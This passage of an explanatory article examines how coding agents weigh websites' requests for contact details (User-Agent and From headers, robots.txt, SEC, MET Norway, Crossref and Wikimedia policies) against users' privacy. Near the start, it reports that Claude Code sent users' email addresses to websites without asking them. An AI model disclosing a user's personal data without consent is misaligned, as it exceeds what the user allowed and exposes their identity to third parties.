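# How coding agents should weigh websites' requests for contact details against their users' privacy

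## What does a website learn when a coding agent contacts it?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code and commands for a user, including commands that contact websites. Many websites and public data services ask automated clients to say who runs them, often with an email address, so that staff can contact someone when a program misbehaves. A person who writes a script by hand decides whether to comply, but a coding agent writes the script itself and may well have the user's email address. In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found that it had given their email addresses to websites without asking them. How much this matters depends partly on what a website can learn about its visitors anyway.

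A user might ask a coding agent for ten years of Amazon's reported revenue. The figures are in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) database of company filings, which anyone may download for free. The SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* says a client may make at most ten requests a second and should declare itself in its User-Agent header, the line of a web request that names the software making it. The sample declaration gives a company name and an administrator's email address. A script that declares nothing can get an "Undeclared Automated Tool" error, for which the SEC's *Webmaster Frequently Asked Questions* prescribes the same header. This happened to Michelle, a researcher on the Statalist forum, whose download command stopped working one June. After several emails, the SEC advised changing the User-Agent.

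The user in this example is one person with a laptop and no company or administrator. The agent has her private address.

### The parts of a request

A request that meets the SEC's wishes could look like this (the user and her details are invented):

```
GET /api/xbrl/companyfacts/CIK0001018724.json HTTP/1.1
Host: data.sec.gov
User-Agent: revenue-script/1.0 jane.doe@example.com
From: jane.doe@example.com
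Accept-Encoding: gzip, deflate
Cookie: session=7f3a91c2
```

The top two lines identify the server and the requested file, which contains figures from Amazon's filings (1018724 is Amazon's number in the SEC's index). HTTP, the protocol of the web, requires only these two lines, and they already reveal what the visitor is interested in.

The User-Agent is free text. By custom it holds the software's name and version, and the SEC wants the contact address there too. The From header is only for the email address of the person responsible for the client. Browsers leave it out. According to http.dev's *From*, the HTTP standard tells them, for privacy reasons, not to send it unless the user has set it up, but encourages automated clients to include it. Few people still rely on it. In a September 2026 snapshot of sixteen verified crawlers (programs that fetch many pages automatically), http.dev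 found that six sent the header regularly, two sometimes and eight not at all. Jane's script could drop the From header and still satisfy the SEC.

Accept-Encoding lists the compression formats that the client can read, and reveals almost nothing about the user. A cookie is a token that a site issues on one visit and gets back on the next. EDGAR doesn't require one, but many services require either a cookie or an API key. Both tie the request to an account, and so to whatever information the user entered when she opened it. On those services, whether the agent gives a contact address matters much less, because the host can already look the user up.

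http.dev warns that an address in the From header travels in the clear, past every intermediary. That is true only of unencrypted connections. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, points out that HTTPS encrypts the path, the headers and the body, and leaves only the name of the host visible on the way. With most sites, then, the party that learns the address is the host, plus anyone with whom the host shares its logs.

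None of the six lines contains Jane's IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply, but the host still has it, along with the time of the request. The SEC publishes its logs, which makes it unusually easy to see what a host can keep. Its *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) cover January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025. For each request, the older set lists the IP address with its last part masked, the date, the time to the second, the document, and whether the User-Agent was empty. It also marks likely crawlers, which the SEC identified by searching the User-Agent for words such as "wget", "python" and "robot". The SEC must have had the User-Agent's full text to do this, but the text is not among the published variables, so the published data would not have revealed an email address in it.

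### Built-in tools and commands the model writes

A coding agent can reach the web through a built-in tool that sends a fixed User-Agent. It can also write and run its own command, in which case the model writes the headers too.

Claude Code has two built-in web tools, WebFetch and WebSearch. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, WebFetch takes a URL and a prompt about the page, downloads the page, and usually gives Claude a smaller model's answer instead of the page's text. Its User-Agent always begins with "Claude-User". *What is Claude-Code?*, a November 2026 profile from Known Agents, a service that tracks automated visitors across thousands of sites, lists full strings that also include a version number and a link to Anthropic's support site. WebFetch has no input for a contact address, so an agent that uses it cannot give the SEC one, even if the user wants it to. WebSearch sends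 a query to Anthropic's search service and gets back titles and URLs. It does not open the listed pages, so those sites receive no visit at that point.

The model runs commands in the user's environment through the Bash tool. It might call curl, a standard command-line download program, or write a few lines of Python. By default, both put their own name and version in the User-Agent, but the model can replace that with any text by adding one argument. Running a command is also the sensible way to look up Amazon's revenue, because WebFetch cuts long pages short and returns an extract, and Anthropic suggests curl when someone needs the unprocessed page. The user may not read the command before it runs, because on the Pro, Max and Team plans Claude Code starts in a mode where a classifier decides most permission prompts for the user.

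| Route | Who writes the User-Agent | Whose IP address the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| WebFetch, on the user's machine | Anthropic | The user's |
| WebSearch | Anthropic | None: the tool does not contact the listed sites |
| curl or a script, on the user's machine | The model | The user's |
| WebFetch, curl or a script, in a cloud session | As above | One belonging to the cloud service |

When McCanna tested WebFetch in Claude Code, it connected to the site directly from his machine, which may surprise people who expect an AI company's servers to fetch the page. The request carried the Claude-User header, and the site would have logged his IP address. For the test, he gave Claude Code a private network interface to exclude other programs' traffic, routed its connections through a proxy that could decrypt them, and had it fetch a sample page and run a search. His write-up didn't establish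 where searches go, but Anthropic's documentation now explains this.

McCanna's test is undated and Claude Code changes every few days, so the result needs checking against newer sources, but it seems to hold. Anthropic's documentation for its desktop app describes the Claude Code engine as making its own web fetches in coding sessions, and cncsmonster, a developer who went through the program's source code, also found that the download leaves from the user's machine. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that WebFetch first sends Anthropic the hostname, without the rest of the URL, to check against a blocklist. Cloud sessions, however, run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, behind a proxy, so a website should see an address from Anthropic's side rather than the user's.

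On a laptop, a website receives the same IP address whether the agent uses WebFetch or curl. But the choice matters a lot for the headers, because only a command that the model writes, such as curl, can include an email address there.

### How the address gets into the context

To send Jane's address, the model must have it in its context, which is all the text a model receives when it produces its next step. Much of that text is material users never wrote, although they tend to think of the context as their conversation.

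Account details are one source of the personal information a coding agent has about its user. *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a post by Aident AI, a company that sells integrations for agents, describes a bug report of 25 July 2026 about Claude Code version 2.1.220. The reporter found that the program had inserted a block headed "userEmail" with a sentence stating the email address the user had signed in with, so the model had the address without anyone having to mention it.

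An agent can also find email addresses in Git, the program that most developers use to record versions of their code. Git labels every recorded change with a name and an email address from its configuration. An agent that looks up that configuration gets the user's address, and one that prints the project's history may get the addresses of everyone who ever contributed. It could then give a host the address of a colleague who has nothing to do with the request. Aident AI advises people to inspect their Git settings themselves, since asking the agent to explain them would copy a private address into its context.

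The agent may also find private details in earlier messages and in the files it reads while working, such as a package description with an author field, a CV, or a settings file with an API key. If Jane asked for help with a letter an hour ago, her signature is probably still in the conversation. Anthropic says that Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default so that users can resume sessions.

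An email address in the model's context rarely comes with an explanation of its purpose. Jane gave Anthropic an address to sign in and gave Git one to label her work, but the model could put either where the SEC asks for a contact. Since 9 November, Claude Code has blocked the most direct way of sending the account email to a website by refusing shell commands that contain it and name a User-Agent (Anthropic, 2026). That description doesn't cover a Git address that differs from the account email.

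### Software, operator and person

A website's owner may want to identify the software contacting the site, the operator who runs that software and can stop it, or the person on whose behalf it runs. The software's name is enough to block a faulty program or to apply robots.txt, the file that sets out which automated clients may fetch which pages.

A company's crawler can give a website the name of its software and a contact address without revealing any individual's personal details. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure, has a test page that displays each request as the server received it, and one copy shows a visit from ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic uses to collect training data. The User-Agent contains the name ClaudeBot/1.0 and a role address at Anthropic, which belongs to a function rather than a named employee. The SEC's sample header follows the same pattern. But people without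 a company fill in the header with whatever details they have. *SEC EDGAR API in R*, a university tutorial from UA Libraries Research Data Services, puts a first name, a last name and an email address in the User-Agent.

With a coding agent, it is less obvious who the operator is. Anthropic makes the software, but Jane runs it on her laptop for her own purposes, and only she can stop it immediately. The support link in WebFetch's header leads a host to Anthropic, which is of limited use if the problem is one runaway script. If the host insists on contact details for the operator, it is asking for Jane's. A company could give a shared mailbox, but Jane is an individual and would have to reveal her identity.

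The host also has to take most of these answers on trust. Anthropic publishes a list of IP addresses that site owners can use to recognise its crawlers. The list cannot cover requests from Claude Code on a laptop, because they come from the laptop's own connection, and Known Agents observes that any client can claim to be Claude Code. A dishonest operator can also invent a contact address, and http.dev judges that decisions about access or blame that depend on the From header "rest on nothing". The host can still use a contact address to write to an operator who gave a real one.

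### Leaving out the name does not make a visitor anonymous

If the agent leaves out Jane's email, the SEC doesn't receive her name, but her IP address may still be enough to identify her.

Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *IQ from IP*, identified large investment institutions from the SEC's published logs without needing a name or email address in any request. The agency had replaced the last of the four numbers in each IP address with a three-letter code, always using the same code for the same number. The researchers obtained logs with complete addresses from another busy website and counted which number appeared most often alongside each code. This gave a distinct match for 236 of the 256 codes, and they settled the remaining 20 by elimination. They then looked up the addresses in a commercial database of organisations and matched the names by hand to the 2,000 largest investment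 institutions. They could follow what 779 of these institutions read, including which executives' share dealings each had looked up.

Jane is harder to identify from her IP address than an investment firm. Large organisations often have blocks of IP addresses registered to them, whereas a home connection uses an address that belongs to the internet provider, which may reassign it or share it among customers. Even among the big institutions, the method missed more than half. The SEC could probably work out Jane's provider and rough location from the address alone, and could link her visits while the address stayed the same. It would normally need the provider's records to learn her name. A VPN, which sends traffic through another company's server, would hide her home IP address, and McCanna notes that Claude Code's fetches follow whatever VPN routing the machine has.

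An email address spares the host all of that work. It often contains the user's name, it stays the same when she moves from her home network to a café, and it matches the one she has given to shops, employers and other websites. With the address, the SEC can see from its log that Jane Doe requested Amazon's figures, rather than just which connection the request came from and when.

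## Where did the custom of leaving a contact address come from?

By the summer of 1993, people who ran websites wanted help telling human visitors from crawlers, which most people then called robots. Server logs recorded visits from both together. In *WWW robots should be identified*, Putz (1993), who worked at the research laboratory Xerox PARC, asked anyone running a robot to publish its IP address so that he could separate its visits from the rest when he drew statistics from his logs. He didn't ask for a name or an email address.

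### Koster's guidelines for robot writers

Martijn Koster, who ran a web server at the British company Nexor, asked people who wrote robots to provide an email address. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) first tried to talk readers out of writing a robot at all, since many already existed. He asked anyone who went ahead to put the robot's name in the User-Agent header (his example was "NottinghamRobot/1.0"), so that server staff could tell it apart from people with browsers, and to put their own email address in the From header. If the robot caused trouble, its author could then talk to the staff "on better terms than if you were hard to track down".

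Much of the other advice assumes that one person wrote the robot, runs it and is sitting nearby. Koster wanted that person to stay logged in while it ran, so that strangers could look them up with finger and chat with them through talk, two programs of the time. They should suspend the robot when they went away for a few days, because "you are the only one who can fix it". A personal email address was the obvious contact in that setting. The custom fits a coding agent less well. Jane, the laptop user who wants Amazon's revenue, can stop the script, but she didn't write it and may not know that it is running.

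Koster's examples suggest that he cared more about being able to reach somebody than about any particular header. His examples of how not to run a robot included one that was visiting sites in January 1994 from a machine at Imperial College London. It sent neither a User-Agent nor a From header, its machine didn't respond to finger, and it belonged to no known project. His better examples included the RBSE-Spider, which ran in December 1993. It had a User-Agent, and people who looked up its machine with finger could talk to its authors. Koster didn't mention a From header for that robot.

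Koster also wanted robots to be slow. He wrote that one document a minute was a lot better than one a second, and that one every five minutes was better still. The SEC now allows ten requests a second, 3,000 times his preferred rate, so a visit that would have alarmed him may be too small for a large host to notice. But he also worried about programs that repeat themselves or run on unattended, and faster networks don't solve those problems.

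### A convention without enforcement

A contact address helps once something has gone wrong, but Koster also wanted to prevent the trouble. In *Important*, a message of 25 February to a mailing list for web developers, Koster (1994) proposed that site owners indicate whether they wanted robots on their server and, if so, in which parts. In the same message, he announced his codes of practice for robot writers and a list of all known robots.

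The proposal became robots.txt. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the incidents behind it. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or downloaded the same files repeatedly. Others had visited unsuitable parts of sites, such as endless trees of generated pages, or scripts where a visit had an effect, like casting a vote. The standard put a site's access rules in one file at a fixed location, so that a robot could find them with a single request.

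The text records a consensus reached on 30 June 1994 between most robot authors and other interested people on a mailing list. No standards body backed it, nobody enforced it, and it didn't guarantee that every robot would comply. Koster could hardly have offered more, as he had no authority over other people's programs. The scheme was quick to adopt because it was voluntary and required no change to servers, browsers or the protocol. Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* on 3 July that, for most robots in operation, support was either already in place or promised soon.

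The technical publisher O'Reilly, in one of its programming books, compared robots.txt to a "Do Not Disturb" sign rather than a locked door. A programmer who ignored it risked being thought a cad, losing access, and having angry complaints reach their boss or system administrator. A host can block a robot without knowing who runs it, but it can't complain to the programmer's boss without some idea of who the programmer is. The voluntary system therefore relied on the custom of identifying oneself, at least for milder sanctions such as complaints.

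### The From header gains a privacy rule

Koster didn't invent the From header, which was already part of HTTP. An early definition survives in *HTTP Request fields*, a page that W3C, the web's main standards body, files under 1992 but that was last edited in May 1994. The header gave the requesting user's name in the format of an email address, whether the user ran a browser or a robot. Servers could use the address for logging and as a weak form of access protection, and the person it named accepted responsibility for the request. The page doesn't mention privacy, but it already separated the person from the software, whose name went into the User-Agent header for statistics and for tracing faulty clients.

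The privacy rule existed by 28 November 1994. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Frystyk Nielsen, 1994), a draft of HTTP/1.0, kept the sentence about responsibility and said that robots in particular should include the header so that people could contact whoever was running them. A note told clients not to send the header without the user's approval, since it might conflict with the user's privacy or their site's security policy. The draft also reversed the advice on access protection, saying that servers should no longer use the header for it.

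The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards in a numbered series called RFCs, issued the finished specification as RFC 1945. *HTTP/1.0* (Berners-Lee, 1996) repeated both rules and gave users more control. Users had to be able to set the address in their preferences, and a browser might offer a switch between open and anonymous browsing. The switch would control whether the browser sent From and the Referer header, which reveals the page a visitor came from. According to another passage, which is mainly about requests that change something on a server, software represents its user online, so its developers should let the user know of actions that could have a significance the user doesn't expect. Giving out an email address during a download seems to be such an action.

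The next version of the protocol, HTTP/1.1, kept nearly the same wording for the definition, with "SHOULD" now in capitals. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *14.22 From* reproduces the passage from RFC 2068, the first HTTP/1.1 specification.

Browser makers had little reason to fill in the From header. In November 1996 a subscriber to the robots mailing list, who had read Koster's advice, asked whether any browser filled it in. Rusch (1996), in *Re*, replied that From was a general-purpose header for identifying the client, whether browser or human. By then, email addresses in logs were also becoming worth stealing. Gourley, Totty and colleagues (2002), in *HTTP*, warned that people who collected addresses for junk mail could abuse the header, and told developers to inform users and give them a choice before sending it.

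### The same request on FTP servers

FTP, an older protocol for transferring files, had a similar custom, and browser makers found a way around it. Many FTP archives let anyone log in under the user name "anonymous". The server still prompted for a password, and users customarily typed their email address. RFC 1635, a 1994 guide to anonymous FTP by Deutsch, Emtage and Marine, describes this as a courtesy that gives archive operators some idea of who uses their archive. Most servers accepted any text, and "guest" was common, but some had begun to refuse "guest" and insist on an address.

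People who logged in to anonymous FTP servers by hand could decide each time what to type as the password. With browsers they lost that choice, because browsers logged in automatically to open FTP links. RFC 1738, the 1994 standard for URLs, specified the end user's email address as the password. Since a web page could include an image from an FTP server, a browser that followed the rule would send the reader's address to that server when it loaded the image, even if the reader hadn't clicked on anything.

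Netscape's browser eventually sent "mozilla@" by default, but users could choose to send their real address. Its successor, Firefox, sent "mozilla@example.com" because, according to a comment in its code, the default had to be a valid email address and nobody can register example.com.

Archive operators still received text formatted like an email address, but it identified only the visitor's browser. They probably lost little, since they had mostly wanted to know who their users were, and a visitor who types "guest" does no harm. Koster, however, wanted someone to write to while a faulty program was still running. A placeholder is useless for that, and arguably worse than an empty field, because staff may spend time writing to it before they realise that nobody will reply.

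### What RFC 9110 asks of clients

The current rule on the From header is in RFC 9110, which the RFC Editor (2022) announced on 6 June 2022 under the title *HTTP Semantics*. It has two parts:

- "A robotic user agent SHOULD send a valid From header field", so that people can contact the person responsible for running it if problems occur on servers, for example because it sends excessive, unwanted or invalid requests.
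- A user agent "SHOULD NOT send a From header field without explicit configuration by ...", because the address could reveal more than the user wants, or more than the security rules of their organisation allow.

A user agent here is any client program that starts a request, including browsers, command-line tools, crawlers and light bulbs. In IETF documents, a capitalised SHOULD means that developers need a good reason to do otherwise, so it is not an absolute requirement. RFC 9110 also advises servers against using the From header to control access, because the address is visible to anyone who receives the request and often ends up in log files and error reports.

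http.dev reads RFC 9110 as giving browsers one instruction and robots another, which is the natural reading and matches the history. The wording of the second part is broader, though, because it covers every user agent, including crawlers. Under the two parts together, a crawler's operator should configure a valid address and the crawler should send it. Nothing in RFC 9110 suggests that a program should find an address for itself.

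It's unclear which part applies to a coding agent, because RFC 9110 doesn't define "robotic" or mention coding agents. Koster's old definition doesn't settle it either. The Web Robots Pages' *The Web Robots FAQ* defines a robot as a program that retrieves a document and then, recursively, all the documents it refers to. Jane's script downloads a single file, so it wouldn't count. If she asked the same agent to start from a company's homepage and collect everything it links to, the script it wrote probably would.

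Programs that fetch pages automatically for one person are older than coding agents. One of Koster's bad examples was Fish Search, an addition to the Mosaic browser that followed links for its user. One copy had fetched 25 documents in under a minute. The question of contact details came up again in 2003 with feed readers, which check news sites on a schedule for one subscriber. Orchard (2003), in *HTTP/1.1 From header and FOAF use in RSS aggregators*, quoted a commenter who set privacy aside for the moment and wondered whether a feed reader could put the user's homepage in the From header, since an email address was only recommended (a "SHOULD"), not required.

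Whether a coding agent counts as a browser or a robot may not matter much for an account email. A browser-like agent should send no address that the user hasn't configured, and although a robot should send a valid address, on the literal reading that address must also come from explicit configuration. Jane gave Anthropic her email to sign in, which isn't the same as configuring a header. The agent wouldn't have to interrupt her every time. RFC 9110 lets a user confirm an automated action through advance settings or run-time options, so a field in the agent's preferences would be enough.

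The rule above covers the From header, so it doesn't strictly apply to the SEC's request for an address in the User-Agent. But a personal address fits the standard even less well there. The User-Agent is meant to identify software, and RFC 9110 warns that needless detail in it raises the risk of identifying users against their wishes. The grammar allows only product names, versions and comments in round brackets. A bare email address doesn't qualify, because a product name can't contain an @ sign. Jane's header would need to read "revenue-script/1.0 (jane.doe@example.com)" to be well formed. Few servers are likely to reject a header because the brackets are missing, but the bare address in the SEC's sample header follows a custom among hosts, not the HTTP standard.

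People also tend to leave out the privacy part of the rule when they pass it on. On Docs.rs, which hosts Rust documentation, a widely used HTTP library's entry on From tells robot authors to send the header but omits the sentence about configuration by the user. Hearth, a developer, still sends the header and recommends it for polite crawlers. But in *Send a From Header When You Crawl*, Hearth found that MDN, a popular reference site for web developers, had changed the SHOULD for robots to a "must". A programmer who learns the custom from pages like these could easily conclude that an automated request needs an email address, and never hear about the privacy part.

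### How robots.txt became a standard

Robots.txt was still an informal convention 25 years after the mailing list agreed on it. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), about half a billion websites relied on it, but its ambiguities made it hard for site owners to write correct rules. Google, Koster and others documented how crawlers and websites were using the file and submitted a draft to the IETF. The draft became RFC 9309 in 2022, with Koster and three Google employees as its authors.

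Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, start from a crawler's product token, the short name by which robots.txt refers to it. The token may contain only letters, hyphens and underscores, and it should also appear in the User-Agent header that the crawler sends. A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which names one or more tokens and then lists the paths that those crawlers may or may not fetch. An invented site might have this file:

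```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/

User-agent: RevenueBot
Disallow: /filings/
Allow: /filings/annual/
```

A crawler first looks for a group with its own token, ignoring case. If several groups match, it combines them. It may fall back on the group marked with an asterisk only if no group matches its token. Within its group, it compares the start of the requested path with each rule, and the longest matching rule wins. If an "allow" and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, the crawler should follow "allow". It may fetch any path that no rule matches.

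| Crawler | Requested path | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevenueBot | /filings/2026/q3.html | Disallow: /filings/ | Disallowed |
| RevenueBot | /filings/annual/2025.html | Both; the "allow" rule is longer (16 characters against 9) | Allowed |
| RevenueBot | /search/amazon | None in its group | Allowed |
| OtherBot | /search/amazon | Disallow: /search/ | Disallowed |

The third row may surprise the site's owner. RevenueBot has its own group, so the general ban on /search/ doesn't apply to it unless the owner repeats the ban in that group.

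RFC 9309 also covers cases where a crawler can't get robots.txt. If the server responds that the file is unavailable, for instance with a "not found" error, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server is failing, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits. If the failure lasts a reasonably long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as unavailable.

According to the introduction to the robots.txt standard, its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and site owners who need real protection should use a security measure such as a password. Listing a secret path in robots.txt is a bad idea because anyone can read the file. Whether AI agents follow such files in practice depends partly on whether their makers think of the agents as crawlers.

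Under RFC 9309, a crawler should have a name and an identification string that describes its purpose. The sample User-Agent contains a product name, a version number and a link to a page about the bot, but no email address, and the protocol neither requires nor recommends a personal contact. A host couldn't write a robots.txt rule for one person's email address, because a product token can't contain an @ sign or a full stop. Jane's script could therefore comply fully with RFC 9309 under the name "revenue-script" without identifying Jane to the host. The host would also have nobody to write to, unless the script's User-Agent linked to a page with a contact on it.

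The IETF is also drafting a way for hosts to express preferences about what AI developers do with their content. Under the drafts, a host that doesn't want its content used to train AI can add a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or its response headers. These preferences don't require a client to identify the person behind a request.

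## What do websites and public data services ask of automated clients today?

Neither HTTP nor robots.txt requires a client to identify who runs it, so hosts that want this information ask for it in their own terms of use. Some require contact details from every automated client. Others offer faster service to clients that provide them, ask only for the software's name, or require people to register for a key or log in. Several hosts have changed their rules since the summer of 2025, partly because of AI crawlers and partly because AI tools now write many of the programs that access their services.

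### Hosts that require a contact

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway), which provides free weather forecasts for the whole world, has one of the strictest rules. The first rule in its *Terms of Service*, last revised on 5 November 2026, is "You must identify yourself". A client must put the application's name or domain in the User-Agent header, and should add a company email address or a link to the company's website. Developers the staff can't contact about a problem "risk being blocked without warning".

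MET Norway's *Frequently Asked Questions* turns that "should" into a requirement: "You must provide contact information!" The staff accept an email address ("preferably non-personal"), a website with a contact form, or a public GitHub repository where they can report a problem. They rule out forums and anything else they would have to register for. Jane could therefore use the forecasts without giving out her private address if she had a repository or a web page, but many people who ask a coding agent for a quick script have neither.

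An agent that invents a contact address to protect its user's privacy would expose the user to a harsher penalty from MET Norway than an agent that sends no address. The service permanently bans clients for deliberate breaches of its terms, including "fake or random strings" in the User-Agent. Copying the sample header for a mobile app from its documentation is also risky, because the header starts with "MyTestApp/0.1" and the server refuses any client that uses that name.

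MusicBrainz, a free database of recorded music, also requires every request to include a URL or email address for reaching the application's maintainers, but it hardly penalizes clients that don't. Under rules that date from January 2012, clients with a blank User-Agent or one of a few library defaults, such as "Python-urllib", share an allowance of 50 requests a second, and the server rejects the excess. The limit of one request a second from each IP address matters more. A client that sends four a second gets no data until it slows down, and providing a contact address doesn't raise the limit.

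The SEC words its rule as a request ("Please declare your user agent"), but its servers may block a script that doesn't comply, as Michelle found. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's inflation and unemployment figures, reserves the right to block robots without "information that can be used to contact the owner". Its notice, last changed in April 2021, doesn't specify a header or a format, so a link to a web page may well be enough. The wording also lets staff ignore an anonymous script that causes no trouble.

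Small sites can be more demanding than government agencies. *You're using a tool with a too-generic User-Agent* (2025), a page from the blog Wandering Thoughts on a University of Toronto server, explains to blocked visitors why their software can't get in. High-volume crawlers, some apparently gathering training data for language models, had been arriving under generic names, and the blog's author was trying to block them all. The author says software other than a browser should state what it is and "who specifically is using" it, which is a direct request for the user's identity.

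### Hosts that reward a contact

Crossref keeps the records behind DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles. Anyone can search them, but clients that give an email address in the URL parameter "mailto" get into what it calls the "polite pool", which has higher limits. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) describes the limits that took effect on 21 July. Polite clients may look up ten single records a second, and anonymous clients five. For searches that return lists, the limits are three a second for polite clients and one for anonymous clients.

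For most users of a coding agent, the difference is tiny. If Jane wanted the details of 200 articles, she would wait 40 seconds instead of 20. A research group that needed a million records would wait a little over two days instead of a little over one, and might reasonably prefer to give an address.

Since July, Crossref has also counted requests by email address, because some heavy users had several IP addresses and could have used them to get around the limits. People who share an address such as info@example.com now share one allowance. If the maker of a coding agent gave its own role address on behalf of all its users, they would have to share three searches a second at Crossref and would probably be better off anonymous. Crossref doesn't check whether addresses work, but it may block clients that repeatedly give invalid ones if it can't reach them when there is a problem.

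The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has long required software other than browsers to send a distinctive name and a contact email or URL in the User-Agent header. Its engineers rarely enforced this until 2025. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy*, a task on their public tracker, they admitted to having been "exceedingly liberal" and proposed phasing in restrictions that August. A script with a library's default User-Agent, such as that of python-requests, would be limited to five requests a second per IP address from 11 August and one from 18 August, then blocked from 25 August. Clients that sent no User-Agent would be blocked after a week. The engineers planned to limit curl and wget to one request a second without blocking them.

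In March 2026, Wikimedia began to introduce hourly limits that depend on how much it knows about a client. According to MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026), a client identified only by its IP address could make 500 requests an hour, and a bot that logged in could make 10,000. Wikimedia put clients with a compliant User-Agent but no login in a separate group, and hadn't yet published a limit for them. All the figures were provisional, and some have evidently changed. The March limit for browsers was 1,000 requests an hour, but Dillo, a small web browser project, quotes a limit of 200 a minute.

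Jane would rarely notice a limit of 500 requests an hour. But she would reach it if she asked her agent to check the Wikipedia article of every company in the S&P 500, and the agent would then have to pause, log in, or say more about who was asking.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Access policy*, which covers its usage statistics, lets operators of automated clients give a link to an outside website or to their user page on one of the wikis instead of an email address. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so staff can leave a message on a user page without learning who the operator is.

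### Hosts that only need the software's name

The US National Weather Service has the loosest rule. It requires a User-Agent but says "This string can be anything". It advises developers to choose something unique, because a program that shares its name with others is more likely to be affected when staff act against one of them. Developers may add a website or an email address if they want to be told when this happens. The service says that a client that sends no User-Agent gets an "access denied" error. The service doesn't publish its rate limit, so UA Libraries' *National Weather Service*, a guide for university researchers, recommends at most one request a second.

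An agent could follow this rule by making up a name such as "blue-heron-4471" for Jane's script and using it every time. The staff could then pick her requests out of the log without knowing anything else about her. Doing the same at MET Norway might get her permanently banned, because MET Norway forbids random strings. An agent therefore can't assume that one weather service will accept what another does.

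OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world, runs a free service called Nominatim that finds the coordinates of an address or place. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, an application must identify itself with its own User-Agent or with a Referer header, and all its users together may make no more than one request a second. Another OpenStreetMap page says the server automatically blocks the IP addresses of clients that exceed this limit and lifts the block after several hours. Neither page mentions a requirement to provide contact details.

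The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Nominatim Usage Policy (aka Geocoding Policy)*, in a copy from May 2026, allows language models to suggest Nominatim only if they point prominently to the policy and explain its restrictions to the user. It bars platforms for "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let an AI write it, from offering Nominatim as a general address lookup. The service may be used only where "the application developer has made a deliberate, informed decision to use it".

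If Jane asks for a map of Amazon's warehouses and the agent sends their addresses to Nominatim without telling her, the agent breaks this rule even if it fills in the User-Agent properly. To comply, it has to stop and tell her about the policy. It could ask her about a contact address in the same message to avoid interrupting her again.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation has a similar rule for the images that make up its map. The User-Agent must name the application and may "optionally" include a contact URL or email. The foundation blocks the default names of common libraries and forbids applications from rotating their name or contact details. It also tells people not to submit personal data to its services. This presumably refers to the data people look up, not the contact field, but the foundation's sample header also avoids personal data by using an address that starts with "maps@".

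### Hosts that use registration instead

MET Norway has a separate service, Frost, for past weather observations. MET Norway's *Terms Of Use* requires every client to have an ID that belongs to a valid email address. The user gives the address once, when she registers, and her requests carry only the ID. One advantage for Jane is that she would normally choose which address to register. MET Norway can still look up the address behind any ID, so she isn't anonymous to it.

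Wikimedia is also pushing people to log in, because it doesn't trust what clients write about themselves. When the new limits came in, a volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years complained that two of his tools had effectively stopped working. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the foundation, replied that the staff didn't want to break community tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". The tools' developers should make each user log in, or run the tools on Wikimedia's own servers. A contact address in the User-Agent wouldn't have helped the staff tell them apart, since a commercial scraper can include one too.

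The National Weather Service plans to replace its User-Agent rule with API keys but gives no date. MET Norway has an experimental service that AI agents can query directly, and its *Terms of service* require no login. Staff may instead use details in the requests to work out which ones come from the same agent application or session. They can then slow down or block that session without asking for the user's name.

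### The rules side by side

The table gives each rule's date where the host states one. None of these hosts asks for the From header, although it is the only part of a request meant for contact details.

| Host and date | What to send, and where | Is a web page or role address enough? | Rate limit | What happens to clients that don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET Norway, forecasts (November 2026) | Application name and contact, in the User-Agent | Yes, either | 20 requests a second for the whole application | Slowing or blocking; a permanent ban for fake identification |
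| MusicBrainz (January 2012) | Application name and maintainers' contact, in the User-Agent | Yes, either | 1 a second per IP address | A shared allowance for clients without a proper name |
| SEC, EDGAR (June 2024) | Company name and administrator's email, in the User-Agent | The sample is a role address; web pages not mentioned | 10 a second | An "Undeclared Automated Tool" error |
| BLS (April 2021) | A contact for the robot's owner, place not specified | Not specified | No fixed figure | Possible blocking |
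| MediaWiki, for Wikimedia (March 2026) | Name and contact in the User-Agent, or a login | Yes, either, or a wiki user page | 500 an hour with only an IP address; 10,000 for a bot that logs in | Slowing, then errors |
| Crossref (July 2026) | Optional email, in the URL | A role address works, but its users share a limit | 5 records or 1 list a second; 10 and 3 with an email | Lower limits; possible blocking for invalid addresses |
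| OpenStreetMap Foundation, Nominatim (May 2026) | Application name, in the User-Agent or Referer | No contact needed | 1 a second for the whole application | A block of several hours for exceeding the limit |
| OpenStreetMap Foundation, map images | Application name and optional contact, in the User-Agent | Yes, either | No fixed figure | Blocking, possibly without notice |
| National Weather Service | Any text and optional contact, in the User-Agent | Yes, either | Not public | An error if the User-Agent is missing |
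| MET Norway, Frost | A client ID | No: the ID needs a valid email address | Advice to store data locally above 1 a second | No access without an ID |

None of these services requires a private email address, except perhaps Frost, and even Frost would presumably accept a role address as valid. But the alternatives take preparation, which makes them harder for an individual to use. Jane would have to set up a web page, a repository or a second mailbox before her agent could use it, and she is unlikely to do that for one download.

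### Why hosts ask

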